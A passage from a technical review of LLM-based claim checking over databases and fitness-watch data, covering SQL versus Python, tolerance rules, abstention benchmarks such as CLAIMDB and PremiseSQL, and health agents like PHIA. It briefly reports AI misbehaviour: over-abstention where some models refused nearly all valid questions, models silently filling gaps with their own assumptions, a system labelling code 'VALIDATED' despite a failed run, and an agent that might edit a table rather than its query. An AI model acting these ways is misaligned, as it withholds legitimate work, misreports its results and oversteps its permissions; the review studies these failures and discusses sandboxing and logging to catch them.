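Missing values are a typical case. Suppose the watch has no step count for Tuesday, and the claim is about days when the user did not take more than 8,000 steps. In SQL, the condition `NOT (steps > 8000)` leaves Tuesday out, because a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false. In pandas, `~(df["steps"] > 8000)` normally includes Tuesday, as if the user had taken 8,000 steps or fewer.

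*Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) turned the BIRD databases into files and had models answer the same 1,534 questions in Python and SQL. Small models did much worse in Python than in SQL, while the strongest did about equally well in both. Mistakes in the program's logic made up 17.5% of the errors in Python and 0.3% of those in SQL. The most common error in both, at around 32%, was misreading a filter condition, such as a vague time period.

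When the models could first ask about unclear points, Qwen3-32B scored almost the same in SQL and Python. The researchers conclude that Python's disadvantage disappears once a request is fully specified. But with the same help, their largest model, Qwen3-Max, scored 80.1% in SQL and 73.2% in Python, which doesn't fit that conclusion.

*BIRD-Persona* (Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with nine models, and SQL did better for eight of them. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on government data files, which average about 210,000 rows and often come with separate documentation.

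| Test | Model | Correct in SQL | Correct in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 52.9% | 36.0% |
| | Qwen3-Max | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| Hill and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 72.1% | 63.4% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 62.3% | 66.6% |
| Hasegawa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14.5% | 30.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1% | 54.5% |

How the reference answers were written may explain part of this reversal. BIRD's questions came with SQL queries, which Hu and colleagues translated into Python. Hasegawa and colleagues had models write Python for their questions, and people then corrected the code. Each test may therefore favour questions that suit the language its reference answers were first written in. The government benchmark also asks for charts, which a SQL query can't produce.

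The wording of a request mattered more than the choice between SQL and pandas. In tests by Hill and colleagues, models averaged 89% in SQL and 77% in pandas when requests specified the tables, the columns, and how to treat ties and missing values. When the same requests used everyday business terms, the averages fell to 56% and 49%. The technical versions supplied much of the solution, since they contained nearly every name and constant in the reference query. Even so, the gap is a good reason to define a claim's terms before a model writes any code.

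SQL is the better default for counts, averages and comparisons between groups in a database. Theologitis and colleagues chose it for CLAIMDB partly because it makes each filter, grouping and ordering explicit, which also helps anyone reading the query. Python is better for files outside a database and for statistics that SQL handles badly, such as fitting a trend.

*Evergreen* combines the two. Its model writes short Python expressions that chain only a fixed set of operations, such as `filter`, `aggregate` and `check`, and a query engine determines how to run them. The engine can also identify a minimal set of rows that justifies the verdict. For the false claim that no review mentions vegan options, this can be a single review, which the user can read without understanding the query.

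### Running the code safely

An agent that finds "USA" where it expected "United States" should change its query, but if it can write to the database, it could change the table instead. Telling it not to may not work, so the checker should connect through an account that has read-only access to just the tables the check needs.

Python needs stronger limits, because a script can delete files or send data over the internet. The usual precaution is to run it in a sandbox, an environment with no access to anything outside it. *Team Anotheroption at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (2025) describes a system that ran its pandas code in a sandbox, with a time limit in case of an endless loop. It ran its SQL on a temporary copy of the data held in memory.

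Query results also need a size limit. Theologitis and colleagues observe that one careless query can return hundreds of thousands of tokens to a model. A cap on the number of rows prevents this, but the software should notify the agent when it cuts a result short. Otherwise the agent may count the rows it received and treat that number as the total.

Software can also inspect a program before running it. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (Rossiello and Subramanian, 2026) describes a system that checks generated code for syntax errors, unsafe imports and columns that don't exist, and sends rejected code back for another attempt. If sample data is available, the system also runs the code. The paper's sample report has the status "VALIDATED" even though its entry for the run-time check is "false". Such a label may mean only that the code looks well formed, which doesn't show that it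 tests the claim.

The test should use a dated, fixed copy of the data. Seattle updates its crime records almost daily, and the rise in property crime that contradicted the city attorney was 269 incidents out of about 41,000. Late reports or corrections could change a difference that small. Someone who runs the same query a few months later and gets a different answer needs to know whether the data changed or the first check was wrong.

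The queries also need to be recorded, because the same model may write different ones if asked again. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* reports tests in which some questions were sent to the same model twice with the same prompt. The SQL differed in 4% of cases for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and in 39% for Llama-3.3-70B, though different queries may still return the same result.

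A useful log contains the claim as the checker interpreted it, the date of the data, the model and its version, and every query in order with its result, including failures. It should also include any comment the agent received about the claimed value. The software should write this log outside the agent's control, so that a reviewer can see how many queries the agent ran before the one in the report.

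## Turning the program's output into a verdict

The step query returned 4 and the health app had claimed 5, so the numbers clearly differed. Many claims are less exact because writers round the figures they publish. A checker therefore needs a rule for how far a result can be from a claim and still support it. It also needs a rule for queries that fail or return nothing.

### Comparing the result with the claim

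CEDAR rounds the result to the precision of the claimed number and then requires the two to be equal. In Jayasekara and Trummer's example, a result of 3.140 matches a claim of 3.1 or 3 but not 3.143. AggChecker, the older system by Jo and colleagues, accepts rounding to any number of significant digits. Under that rule, an average of 8,450 steps a day supports a claim of 8,000, because 8,450 is 8,000 to one significant digit. Whether that is too generous depends on whether the claimant meant exactly 8,000 or 8,000 to the nearest thousand. Rounding makes sense only when the claimed number is a reported value. In "more than 8,000 steps", the 8,000 is a limit, so the program should compare it with the unrounded count.

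A more precise claim makes it easier to tell how the claimant calculated the figure. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* examines a claim that recycled water made up 55.82% of a mining company's operational water use over seven years. Dividing the seven-year totals gives 55.82%, while averaging the seven yearly percentages gives 55.76%, so only the first method matches the claim to two decimal places. Both would match a claim of "56%", and both would match the original claim if the checker allowed a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. The checker in that paper accepts matches "within a reasonable tolerance", which leaves the model to judge what is reasonable. It is safer to settle the tolerance before running the query, as with the readings of an ambiguous claim.

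Any such rule has a cut-off. If the claimed figure is 13%, a result of 13.49% supports it and one of 13.51% contradicts it. Some of the errors that Jo and colleagues found in published articles were very small. A summary of a 2016 survey of programmers gave the share who were only self-taught as 13%, while the data gave 14%, which Jo and colleagues put down to a rounding error or typo. A newspaper article reported that two politicians had given money to 64 candidates, but the data showed 63. Few readers would have drawn a different conclusion from the right numbers. A verdict of "contradicted" alone makes these errors look as serious as a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten, so the checker should also return the calculated value.

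The article on suspensions in American football was probably right when its author wrote it. It counted three lifetime bans for repeated substance abuse, but the database held four. The author said the data changed more than three weeks after the article came out.

For names and other text, CEDAR compares the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the claimed answer and the query's answer. It treats the query as plausible if their similarity exceeds 0.7 and the claim as correct if it exceeds 0.8. This tolerates abbreviations and spelling mistakes, but two different answers can also be close in meaning, such as two drivers from the same racing team. On 50 text claims from Wikipedia, CEDAR caught every false claim, but only a third of the claims it flagged were false. The scores don't show how much the text comparison contributed to this result. A list of accepted alternatives,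 such as "USA" for "United States", would be stricter and easier for a reviewer to inspect.

Different units can also cause a mismatch. On 20 claims from Wikipedia, CEDAR's F1 score was 94.7% when the claim and the data used the same units and 88.9% when they didn't. Most articles showed no difference, and the clearest loss was one claim that CEDAR could not verify when the units had to be converted.

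### When a query fails or returns nothing

A verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" needs evidence from the data. A query that fails provides none, and an empty result can mean several things.

| What the query does | What it may mean | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to run | The code is faulty or the connection dropped | Repair it and try again, then abstain |
| Returns no rows | No such records exist, or a filter removed them by mistake | Test each filter separately |
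| Returns a missing value | The query averaged a column over no records | Count the records, and abstain if there are none |
| Returns 0 | The true count is zero, or a filter matched nothing | Confirm that the filter's values occur in the data |

Theologitis and Suciu point out that an empty result may be the first sign of a logical mistake in a query. Even when the query is right, the dataset may be incomplete. If a watch has no record of a run, its owner may have run without it.

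In *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents*, the model that carries out a test can return "revise" when the instructions are unclear, and another model then rewrites them. This is useful because a faulty test doesn't have to produce a verdict.

CEDAR has only two labels, correct and incorrect. If at least one query runs but no result matches the claim, CEDAR marks the claim as incorrect. If none of its methods produces a query that runs, CEDAR marks the claim as correct by default, on the assumption that the data cannot settle it.

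An author proofreading an article may not mind this default, since it avoids flags with no evidence behind them. But a reader who sees no flag will probably assume that the figure passed a test, when it may not have been tested at all. A spell checker, which Jayasekara and Trummer use as their comparison, does the reverse and underlines words it doesn't recognise. The default is worse when the purpose is to oversee the claimant, because the harder a claim is to translate into a query, the more likely it is to pass. It also inflates the checker's measured accuracy, because most claims in articles are true and "correct" is therefore usually the right guess for an untested claim. The published scores do not separate these guesses from the results of actual tests.

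AggChecker can make the opposite mistake. It flags a claim when the result of its most likely query doesn't match the claimed number, even if that query is the wrong one. Jo and colleagues report that its top-ranked query was right for only 58.4% of claims.

A third verdict avoids both problems because the checker can count a failed query as missing evidence, as it might for patient records. The checker should also report whether it abstained because the database has no relevant record or because no query would run. In the second case, the limitation is in the checker, and a better one might still settle the claim.

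### CLAIMDB: a test with three verdicts

Theologitis and colleagues released CLAIMDB in January 2026 to test whether models can choose among all three verdicts when the data is too large to read. It contains 53,368 claims about 80 databases from BIRD, on subjects from school enrolment to Formula 1. On average, a claim's database has 11 tables and 4.6 million records.

The researchers started with about 11,000 BIRD questions and their reference queries. They kept questions whose queries combined a lot of data, for example by sorting it, averaging it or joining three or more tables, and dropped any whose answer had more than ten rows. This left about 6,500 questions. They ran each reference query and gave the question and its answer to GPT-5, which wrote claims that agreed with the answer, claims that conflicted with it, and claims that the database could not settle.

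One question asked which California cities had the lowest school enrolment. The undecidable claims that GPT-5 wrote for it show the three kinds in CLAIMDB:

- An *out-of-schema* claim concerns something the database doesn't record, such as whether most families in Hyampom choose homeschooling.
- A *counterfactual* claim concerns something that didn't happen, such as what enrolment in Pinecrest would have been if the city had opened a new campus in 2020.
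- A *subjective* claim expresses an opinion, such as that Emigrant Gap has the most nurturing learning environment of four cities.

Three smaller models from other companies then checked whether each claim was labeled correctly and made sense on its own, and whether the undecidable claims revealed the names of tables or columns. A claim was removed if any of the three rejected it, which eliminated about 14% of the claims. To test the panel, people checked 150 claims by hand and found four bad ones, all of which the panel had rejected. This is weak evidence, since a panel that caught only half of all bad claims would still catch all four one time in 16. The panel also treated BIRD's answers as correct, so it could not detect a wrong reference query. To limit this problem, the researchers drew their test claims from the part of BIRD that others had cleaned up most.

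The public test set has about 1,000 claims, split evenly among three verdicts, so random guessing would score 33%. Some out-of-schema claims are too easy to spot, such as a claim about a police commander's law degree when the database covers crime, so the test set uses the out-of-schema and counterfactual claims closest in meaning to the original question and answer. One such claim is that crime in Chicago's Central district disproportionately involves tourists. A model has to check whether the database records anything about victims.

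Theologitis and colleagues tested 30 models, each of which could make up to 20 SQL calls per claim. GPT-5 mini led with 82.7%, and 17 models scored below 55%. Without access to the database, GPT-5 mini scored 36.7%, so it had not simply memorised the answers. The table gives the share of claims that received the right verdict, for some of the models:

| Model | All claims | Supported | Contradicted | Undecidable |
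|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 75.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 95.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 79.9% | 93.4% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.0% | 66.9% | 68.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 30.6% | 31.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 41.6% | 16.5% | 12.4% | 95.2% |

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rightly almost never abstained when the data could settle a claim, but they also gave a verdict on 22% and 32%, respectively, of the claims that no query could settle. The researchers describe the best commercial models as strongly biased against abstaining, but these two still abstained on most undecidable claims, so the bias is milder than that description suggests. Many open models abstained too often. Qwen3 8B abstained on 94% of undecidable claims, but only because it abstained on most of the others too. The commercial model GPT-4.1 nano also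 abstained too often, on more than 80% of all claims.

The best models also did much better on false claims than on true ones, probably because a wrong query seldom returns the claimed number by chance. A wrong query therefore usually leads to a verdict of "false", which is a false alarm if the claim is true but the correct verdict if it is false. The 95.2% for contradicted claims may therefore include some that were tested with a wrong query.

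Few of these mistakes came from broken code. GPT-5 mini's queries ran successfully 93% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 99%, and the failed queries were spread evenly between right and wrong verdicts. Theologitis and colleagues conclude that the models mostly went wrong in reasoning about which queries to write and how to combine them. Some of the apparent mistakes may instead be due to wrong labels from BIRD.

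### Abstention in newer models

CLAIMDB's published results cover small commercial models and open models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. Newer tests on other tasks suggest that stronger models still have difficulty abstaining at the right times.

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,800 database questions, each in its original form and with an added flaw, such as an ambiguous term, a contradiction or a reference to missing data. When the instructions only asked for SQL, the models detected 32% of the flaws on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 49%, and GPT-6.1 Sol detected 42%. Warning the models that a question might contain an error raised the average to 67%, but lowered the share of valid questions for which they wrote SQL from 99% to 90%. When the instructions said that the question was flawed, the models detected 93% of the flaws but wrote SQL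 for only 52% of the valid questions, and Qwen3.5-397B refused nearly all of the valid ones.

Under the milder warning, the models noticed 97% of the questions that contradicted themselves but only 24% of the ambiguous ones. Lin and colleagues found that in 73% of the 8,000 failures they examined, the model had filled a gap with its own assumption without saying so. The models worked only from the schema and answered questions rather than checking claims, so these percentages don't apply to a checker that can explore the data. But the trade-off probably does, so a prompt that urges caution needs testing on both claims the data can settle and claims it can't.

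*CausalDS* (2026) tests agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on questions about cause and effect in simulated data, including questions that the data cannot answer. Models that got nearly every answerable question right still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. As in CLAIMDB, errors in running code were the least common type of failure.

On satellite images, recent models did much better at recognising missing evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer to every question. Ten of the models chose it in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in five. But some of the newest models abstained too readily. On recognition questions that needed a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98.0% of the rest. The older GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest.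 GPT-6 Sol therefore gave the right answer in about 72% of all runs and GPT-6 Astra in about 41%. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice if a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict. However, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently answered 12 of the 25 questions that GPT-6 Astra always declined, so there was enough evidence to answer those 12.

### How many flags are right

CEDAR's results on the 392 AggChecker claims show how much the value of a flag depends on the number of false claims. CEDAR flagged 89.6% of the false claims (its recall), and 59.7% of its flags were right (its precision). Jo and colleagues put the share of false claims in this collection at 12%. They don't give the count, but 48 is the only count that rounds to 12% and fits the recall figures in their paper (for example, 34 of 48 is 70.8%).

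With 48 false claims, CEDAR's scores correspond to these counts:

| | CEDAR flagged it | CEDAR did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim was false | 43 | 5 missed errors |
| The claim was true | 29 false alarms | 315 |

CEDAR gave the right verdict on 358 of the 392 claims, or 91%, but a checker that marked every claim as correct would have scored 88%.

CEDAR flagged 43 of 48 false claims (89.6%) and 29 of 344 true ones (8.4%). If those two rates hold elsewhere and a share *p* of the claims is false, the share of flags that are right is

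0.896*p* / (0.896*p* + 0.084(1 − *p*)).

For every 1,000 claims, this gives:

| Share of claims that are false | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 83 | 10% |
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 80 | 36% |
| 20% | 179 | 21 | 67 | 73% |
| 50% | 448 | 52 | 42 | 91% |

CEDAR's results show the same effect. Jayasekara and Trummer also tested it on 100 claims from TabFact. The published scores are consistent with 34 false claims, of which CEDAR caught 29, and 66 true ones, of which it wrongly flagged four. Its recall of 85.3% was slightly lower than on the AggChecker claims, and its false-alarm rate of 6% was similar. Yet 87.9% of its flags were right, compared with 59.7% on AggChecker, mainly because a much larger share of the TabFact claims was false.

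The two rates may depend on who makes the claims. Numbers that a language model invents could be easier or harder to catch than a journalist's typing errors. The recall figure also comes from only 48 false claims, so catching one more or one fewer would change it by about two percentage points. A higher false-alarm rate would make rare errors even harder to find. In CLAIMDB, GPT-5 mini marked more than a fifth of the true claims as false. At that rate, if 1% of claims were false and the rest true, only about 4% of the claims it flagged would be false.

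### Choosing a threshold and sending flags to people

A flag that is right only 10% of the time can still be worth reading. Someone who reviews ten such flags will find about one error, so the reviews are worthwhile if correcting that error justifies the effort of all ten. It clearly does when the error is in a patient's drug dose, but perhaps not when it is in a remark about last week's step count.

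Some checkers have a setting that changes how readily they flag a claim. In AggChecker it is *p*, the share of claims assumed to be true. Lowering it catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Jo and colleagues set it at 0.999 because that worked best on their data, although only about 88% of the claims were true. Their paper also shows why recall is misleading by itself. A version that matched queries to claims by keywords alone caught 45 of the 48 false claims, but only 13.3% of its flags were right. It must have flagged about 338 of the 392 claims, which is little better than flagging them all.

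When errors are rare, most of the effort should go into reducing false alarms. A tolerance that ignores trivial differences will remove some of them. Another option is to check each flagged claim again and keep the flag only if both checks agree. With CEDAR's rates and 1% of claims false, a second check whose mistakes were independent of the first check's would raise the share of flags that are correct from 10% to 53%, but lower the share of errors caught from 90% to 80%. The gain would be smaller if the same model did both checks.

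When errors are common, unflagged claims need attention too. If half of all claims are false, about one in ten of the claims that CEDAR leaves unflagged is false, compared with about one in 900 if only 1% of all claims are false.

To choose between these approaches, someone has to estimate the share of false claims, usually by checking a random sample by hand. A small sample gives little information about rare errors. If 1% of claims are false, a sample of 100 will contain no false claims 37% of the time.

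Reviewers seem to use the program's flags better when they check one short passage at a time. Jo and colleagues recruited workers online to check claims with AggChecker or a spreadsheet, without any training. When the task covered a whole article, workers using AggChecker found 56% of the errors, and 53% of the claims they marked as false were false. When it covered a single paragraph, those figures rose to 86% and 96%. Workers using the spreadsheet found none of the errors in the article and 42% of those in the paragraph. Few people completed the longer task, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

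Each flag should come with the sentence, the query in plain language, its result and the difference from the claimed number. A reviewer can then quickly dismiss a false alarm caused by a misread sentence. Abstentions belong in a separate list because they need different work, such as finding another dataset, asking the claimant what they meant, or writing the query that the model could not.

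## Answering questions and checking statements about wearable data

Data from fitness watches is well suited to checking claims because the tables are small, most columns have plain names, and the owner can often tell whether a result is plausible. However, most published tests in this area measure how often a model answers questions correctly, not how often it judges claims correctly.

### What a watch stores and what people say about it

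Merrill and colleagues at Google built the Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA), which works with two tables. One has a row for each day, with the step count, bedtime and waking time, minutes in each stage of sleep, resting heart rate, heart rate variability (how much the time between beats varies) and a stress score. The other has a row for each workout, with its type, start and end, distance, average heart rate and calories burned.

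Even tables this simple are easy to misread. The sleep figures in a daily row describe the night before. To check whether the user walks more after a good night's sleep, a program has to compare two values in the same row, but to check whether the user sleeps better after a run, it has to match each run with the next day's row. A program that used the same row for both claims would run without errors but test the second claim on the wrong nights.

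Gaps are common because people take their watches off to charge them or forget to put them back on. A study that supplied data to a later Google system required participants to wear their device on at least three of every four days. Someone who barely met this requirement would have no data for three or four days in a fortnight, which would make many claims about "every night" impossible to settle. Missing workouts are harder to notice than missing days, since a day without exercise has no row in the workout table anyway.

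Statements about wearable data range from single figures ("your longest run last month took 52 minutes") to judgements ("you're getting fitter"). Many compare the user with a guideline or with other people. In one worked example in PHIA's prompt, the average is 6,992 steps a day, and the model's answer is that this is lower than the recommended 10,000. A program can confirm the average and the comparison, but the recommendation comes from outside the data and needs its own source.

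### How PHIA works and how well it did

PHIA uses the same ReAct pattern as CEDAR's agent, but it runs Python instead of SQL and can also search the web. In the step-count example, it first averages steps, active minutes and resting heart rate. It then adds sleep to the analysis, runs a second program, and searches for advice on sleeping longer. Merrill and colleagues compared PHIA with a simpler version that wrote code in a single step and could not react to the result, and with one that read the table as text and did the arithmetic in prose.

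The main test used about 4,000 questions generated from templates, such as how many days the user had slept for less than a given number of minutes. Some questions needed both tables, such as the user's average running speed on days with a certain amount of sleep. A few were odd, such as those from a template that asks for the median number of steps taken yesterday, although the table holds only one count per day.

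To protect privacy, the researchers used synthetic users, whose records imitate those of real people. They generated 56 and used four in the test. The large number of questions therefore covers only four users' records, and an unusual gap in one record could affect about a quarter of the questions. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference answer to within two digits of precision.

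| | PHIA | Code in a single step | Reading the table as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 74% | 22% |
| Responses whose code raised an error | 19.2% | 39.5% | – |
| Recovery after an error | 11.4% | 0% | – |

The error rates cover only responses that used code. All three versions ran on Gemini Ultra 1.0, so their scores are out of date, even though the final paper came out in *Nature Communications* only in 2026. Comparing the versions is more useful than the scores themselves, because it shows how much the same model gained from running code and then from seeing the result.

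The researchers also had seven data scientists judge the code behind 595 responses, with three judges per response, without telling them which system had written it. Other raters, who could not program, judged the answers using plain-English translations of the code. The data scientists rated PHIA's code significantly higher overall and found fewer invented results, such as an average sleep time converted into the wrong number of hours. But they found no significant difference in whether the code used the right columns, covered the right period or interpreted the question correctly. Such mistakes usually produce no error message for an agent to react to. Two experts who sorted the errors by type did find that PHIA misread the data less often, so the loop may also have reduced silent errors somewhat, though the evidence that it reduced crashes is stronger.

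Some crashes were useful. When asked about unusual breathing rates in the last month, PHIA wrote code for a breathing-rate column that the table didn't have, and the code failed. A checker could abstain when that happens. If the model had substituted heart rate variability, the code would have returned a number instead of failing.

### From right answers to right verdicts

PHIA was never tested on confirming or rejecting statements, so its rates of false alarms and missed errors were not measured. They can be estimated from its accuracy, but the estimate depends on the form of the claim.

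Take a claim that states an exact value, and suppose that the checker calculates the right number with probability *a*. If the claim is true, the checker confirms it when its own number is right and otherwise rejects it. If the claim is false, the checker confirms it only if its own number is wrong and happens to equal the claimed one. Let *m* be the probability that a wrong result matches the claim in this way. Then

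false-alarm rate = 1 − *a*

missed-error rate = (1 − *a*) × *m*

If the checker were as accurate as PHIA (84%), it would reject about 16% of true claims. It would confirm only 0.8% of false claims if one in 20 of its wrong results matched the claim. The best models on CLAIMDB were also more likely to reject a true claim than to confirm a false one.

A checker like this catches nearly every error but also flags many true claims. If 5% of an app's exact-value claims were false, only about a quarter of those the checker flagged would actually be false.

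The value of *m* isn't always small. Many claims about wearable data are counts of days in a week, which can only be whole numbers from 0 to 7. If both the claimant and the checker tend to be wrong by one day, they will often be wrong in the same direction. When *m* is one half, the missed-error rate rises to 8%. It can rise much further if the claimant and the checker are the same model, because they are then likely to get the same questions wrong for the same reason.

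Claims of the form "more than X" are different, because the checker's number only has to fall on the right side of X. For instance, the step counts from the first example average 8,653 a day. A program that treats the end date as the first day to exclude would leave out Sunday's 7,150 steps and return 8,903.

| Claim about the daily average | The claim is | Verdict based on 8,903 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,653 steps | True | Contradicted (a false alarm) |
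| 8,450 steps | False | Contradicted (right) |
| More than 8,000 steps | True | Supported (right) |
| More than 8,700 steps | False | Supported (a missed error) |

The faulty program rejects both claims about exact values, one of them correctly by luck, and supports both claims about thresholds. If *w* is the probability that a wrong result falls on the wrong side of the threshold, then the false-alarm rate and the missed-error rate are both (1 − *a*) × *w*. *w* might be 10% when the user's average is far from the threshold and 50% when it is close, so each rate would be 1.6% in the first case and 8% in the second.

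A threshold claim therefore causes fewer false alarms than an exact one, but a faulty calculation is more likely to let a false claim through. This matters because a person reviewing flags may notice a false alarm, whereas nobody looks at a false claim that has passed. The checker can reduce the risk by reporting how close its result was to the threshold. A result of 8,903 against a threshold of 8,700 should be rechecked, especially if leaving out one day would change the verdict.

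These estimates assume that a checker is as accurate on claims as PHIA was on questions. It could be more accurate, because the claimed number gives a clue about what the claimant meant, or less accurate, because the templates specified the measure and period more clearly than a health app usually does.

### Planning an analysis before writing the code

Google's next system plans the analysis before it writes code. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes three cooperating agents, one each for data science, medical knowledge and coaching. It first appeared in 2025, and *Nature* published it in October 2026. The data science agent turns a question such as "Am I getting more fit?" into a written plan that names the measures, the period, how to handle missing values and the statistical test. It then writes Python that follows the plan.

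This division suits checking because a reviewer can read and reject a plan before any result exists. The two stages can also be tested separately.

The researchers worked with data scientists on a list of 26 items for scoring plans. Ten experts used it to rate plans written by several models, and the researchers then built an automatic rater that agreed closely with the experts (an intraclass correlation of 0.838, where 1 is perfect agreement). By this measure, the agent's plans scored 75.6%, compared with 53.7% for those of the underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

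The largest gain was in checking whether the data were sufficient, where the agent scored 66.5%, compared with 5.3% for the model alone. The model alone almost never planned to look for missing days before drawing a conclusion. The agent's instructions fixed much of this, but under many of its plans the agent would still give a verdict when it should abstain.

Claims about relationships also need enough data. A worked example in PHIA's prompt reports that resting heart rate has a correlation of 0.24 with deep sleep and 0.36 with REM sleep. The model's answer to the user is that resting heart rate tends to rise slightly as both kinds of sleep increase. Averages in the prompt's other examples are consistent with a table of 31 days. If the correlations come from the same table, deep sleep and resting heart rate would show a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.24 about 19% of the time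 even if they were unrelated. The code ran and the arithmetic is right, but 31 days are too few to support the statement about deep sleep.

To test the coding stage, seven data scientists wrote 173 unit tests for 25 questions with highly rated plans. Unit tests are small checks that a program returns the right result for a given input, and many of these covered difficult cases, such as very little data. The agent's code passed 75.5% of the tests at the first attempt, compared with 58.4% for the model alone. Errors in handling data, which usually make the later steps wrong too, fell from 25.4% to 11.0%.

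The agent could then retry up to five times, but only if its code had failed to run, and this raised the pass rate to 79.0%. The retries removed about one in seven of the failures. About a fifth of the tests still failed, even though the experts had specified exactly what the code should do. Some of these failures must have been hard to repair, and others probably came from code that ran but returned the wrong result, which would not have triggered a retry.

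The newer agent's 79% and PHIA's 84% measure different things, so the lower score doesn't show that the newer agent is worse. PHIA's score is the share of mostly simple questions that it answered correctly. The newer agent's is the share of tests passed, and one question can have several tests, including tests of cases that an ordinary user's data would never produce. The 79% also doesn't estimate how often the whole system would be right, because it was calculated assuming a good plan, and even perfect code gives an incorrect verdict if it follows an incorrect plan.

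Heydari and colleagues report that the design also helped when they tried it with GPT and Claude models. The full system is slow, averaging 205 seconds and 6.5 model calls per response, compared with 36 seconds and three calls for PHIA. Checking a single step count doesn't need three agents, so a checker could use a plain query for simple claims and keep the longer procedure for claims like "you're getting fitter".

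### Reading 500 days of data without code

PHIA's test used made-up records, and Gemini Ultra 1.0 did badly when it had to read a table as text. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models on real records, using 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 users. Each question came with the user's age, sex and other details, and up to 500 days of data on 16 daily measures, or as many as 8,000 values. Some questions also came with blood test results.

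About two-thirds of the questions are about the data, for example which two measures move together most strongly or how long a value took to return to normal. The rest require some knowledge of health. A program calculated the correct answer to every question from the user's records. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

In the main test, 14 models had to read the data without running code. They scored between 19.6% (Llama-3.2-3B) and 72.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with Claude Opus 4.6 at 60.2% and GPT-5.4 at 51.2%. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on questions about the data than on questions about health.

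The researchers gave only GPT-5.4 access to Python, and its score rose by 20 points:

| Questions | GPT-5.4 reading the data | GPT-5.4 with Python |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.2% | 71.3% |
| About the data | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| About health | 63.5% | 68.1% |
| One measure | 59.1% | 63.8% |
| Several measures | 45.7% | 76.5% |

Changing how the data was presented had little effect on the score, and replacing the text with charts lowered it to 36.6% or less. The gain came from calculation, especially on questions that combine several measures.

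But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.4% on the data questions without any code, slightly more than GPT-5.4 managed with it. So for a record of this size, a strong model that only reads the data can match a weaker one that runs code. Without code, though, a reviewer has no program to inspect. Gemini correctly answered 94.4% of the questions that asked it to count unusual periods, but only 35.9% of those about recovery time. Lee and colleagues didn't test Gemini with Python, so it is unknown how much code would help the best model.

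Their results also show why a plausible statement about someone's health may not have come from that person's data. Some pairs of measures, such as steps and calories burned through activity, are related almost by definition. For others, such as resting heart rate and stress, the relationship varies from person to person. The researchers compared questions about both kinds of pair, choosing pairs that were equally strongly related in the user's records. GPT-5.4, without code, got 63.2% of the questions right for the predictable pairs and 15.0% for the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% and 36.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 94% on both. The second group of questions was small, so the margins of error are wide.

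A model that answers from general knowledge will often be right, because most people do burn more calories when they walk more. It goes wrong when the user is an exception, which is when the user's own records are worth checking. A query calculates the correlation from those records, so the result doesn't depend on the model's general knowledge, but the model still has to report it accurately.

WearableQA is probably easier than checking real claims, for two reasons. First, Lee and colleagues kept only strong, stable patterns. For example, a correlation had to have an absolute value of at least 0.5 and keep the same sign in both halves of the period. They also discarded users for whom the answer was unclear, whereas a checker can't discard hard cases and would have to abstain on many of them. Second, the ten answer options help an agent that can run code, because a result that matches none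 of them is a sign that something went wrong.

### Checking what a health assistant tells its user

An assistant's reply usually mixes figures, comparisons and explanations, and users can't easily tell which parts came from their data. In one test by Heydari and colleagues, 17 people compared answers from the medical-knowledge agent with those from the underlying Gemini model. They judged 96.9% of the agent's answers trustworthy and 38.7% of the model's, although they rated the two about equally on whether the answers were based on the user's data. Their trust evidently depended on other things, perhaps including the agent's citations, which they also preferred.

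Some researchers have begun to compare such text with the records directly. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) uses data from sensors that track the health and behaviour of people with dementia in their homes. Fixed rules search the data for abnormal values and lasting changes to list the events that a summary should mention. Comparing a model's summary with this list shows which events the model left out or made up. The paper reports that standard scores, which measure whether a text agrees in meaning with its source, largely miss these errors.

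This method can detect omissions, which checking claims one by one cannot. If an assistant reports six true facts about a user's week but leaves out three days of unusually high heart rate, every claim will pass. To detect the omission, a program has to search the data for events without being given a claim. However, the rules define what counts as an event, so the program will miss any change that no rule describes.

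Different rules can also produce different verdicts on the same statement. Suppose an assistant tells its user, "Your resting heart rate was unusually high on Thursday." Lee and colleagues treat a value as elevated if it is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the user's average for the last 28 days. In the breathing-rate example, PHIA's code looked for values more than two standard deviations from the average. If the user's average is 58.5 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 62 is 1.75 standard deviations above it, so the statement is true under the first rule and false under the second. An app that makes many statements like this should choose one rule and publish it.

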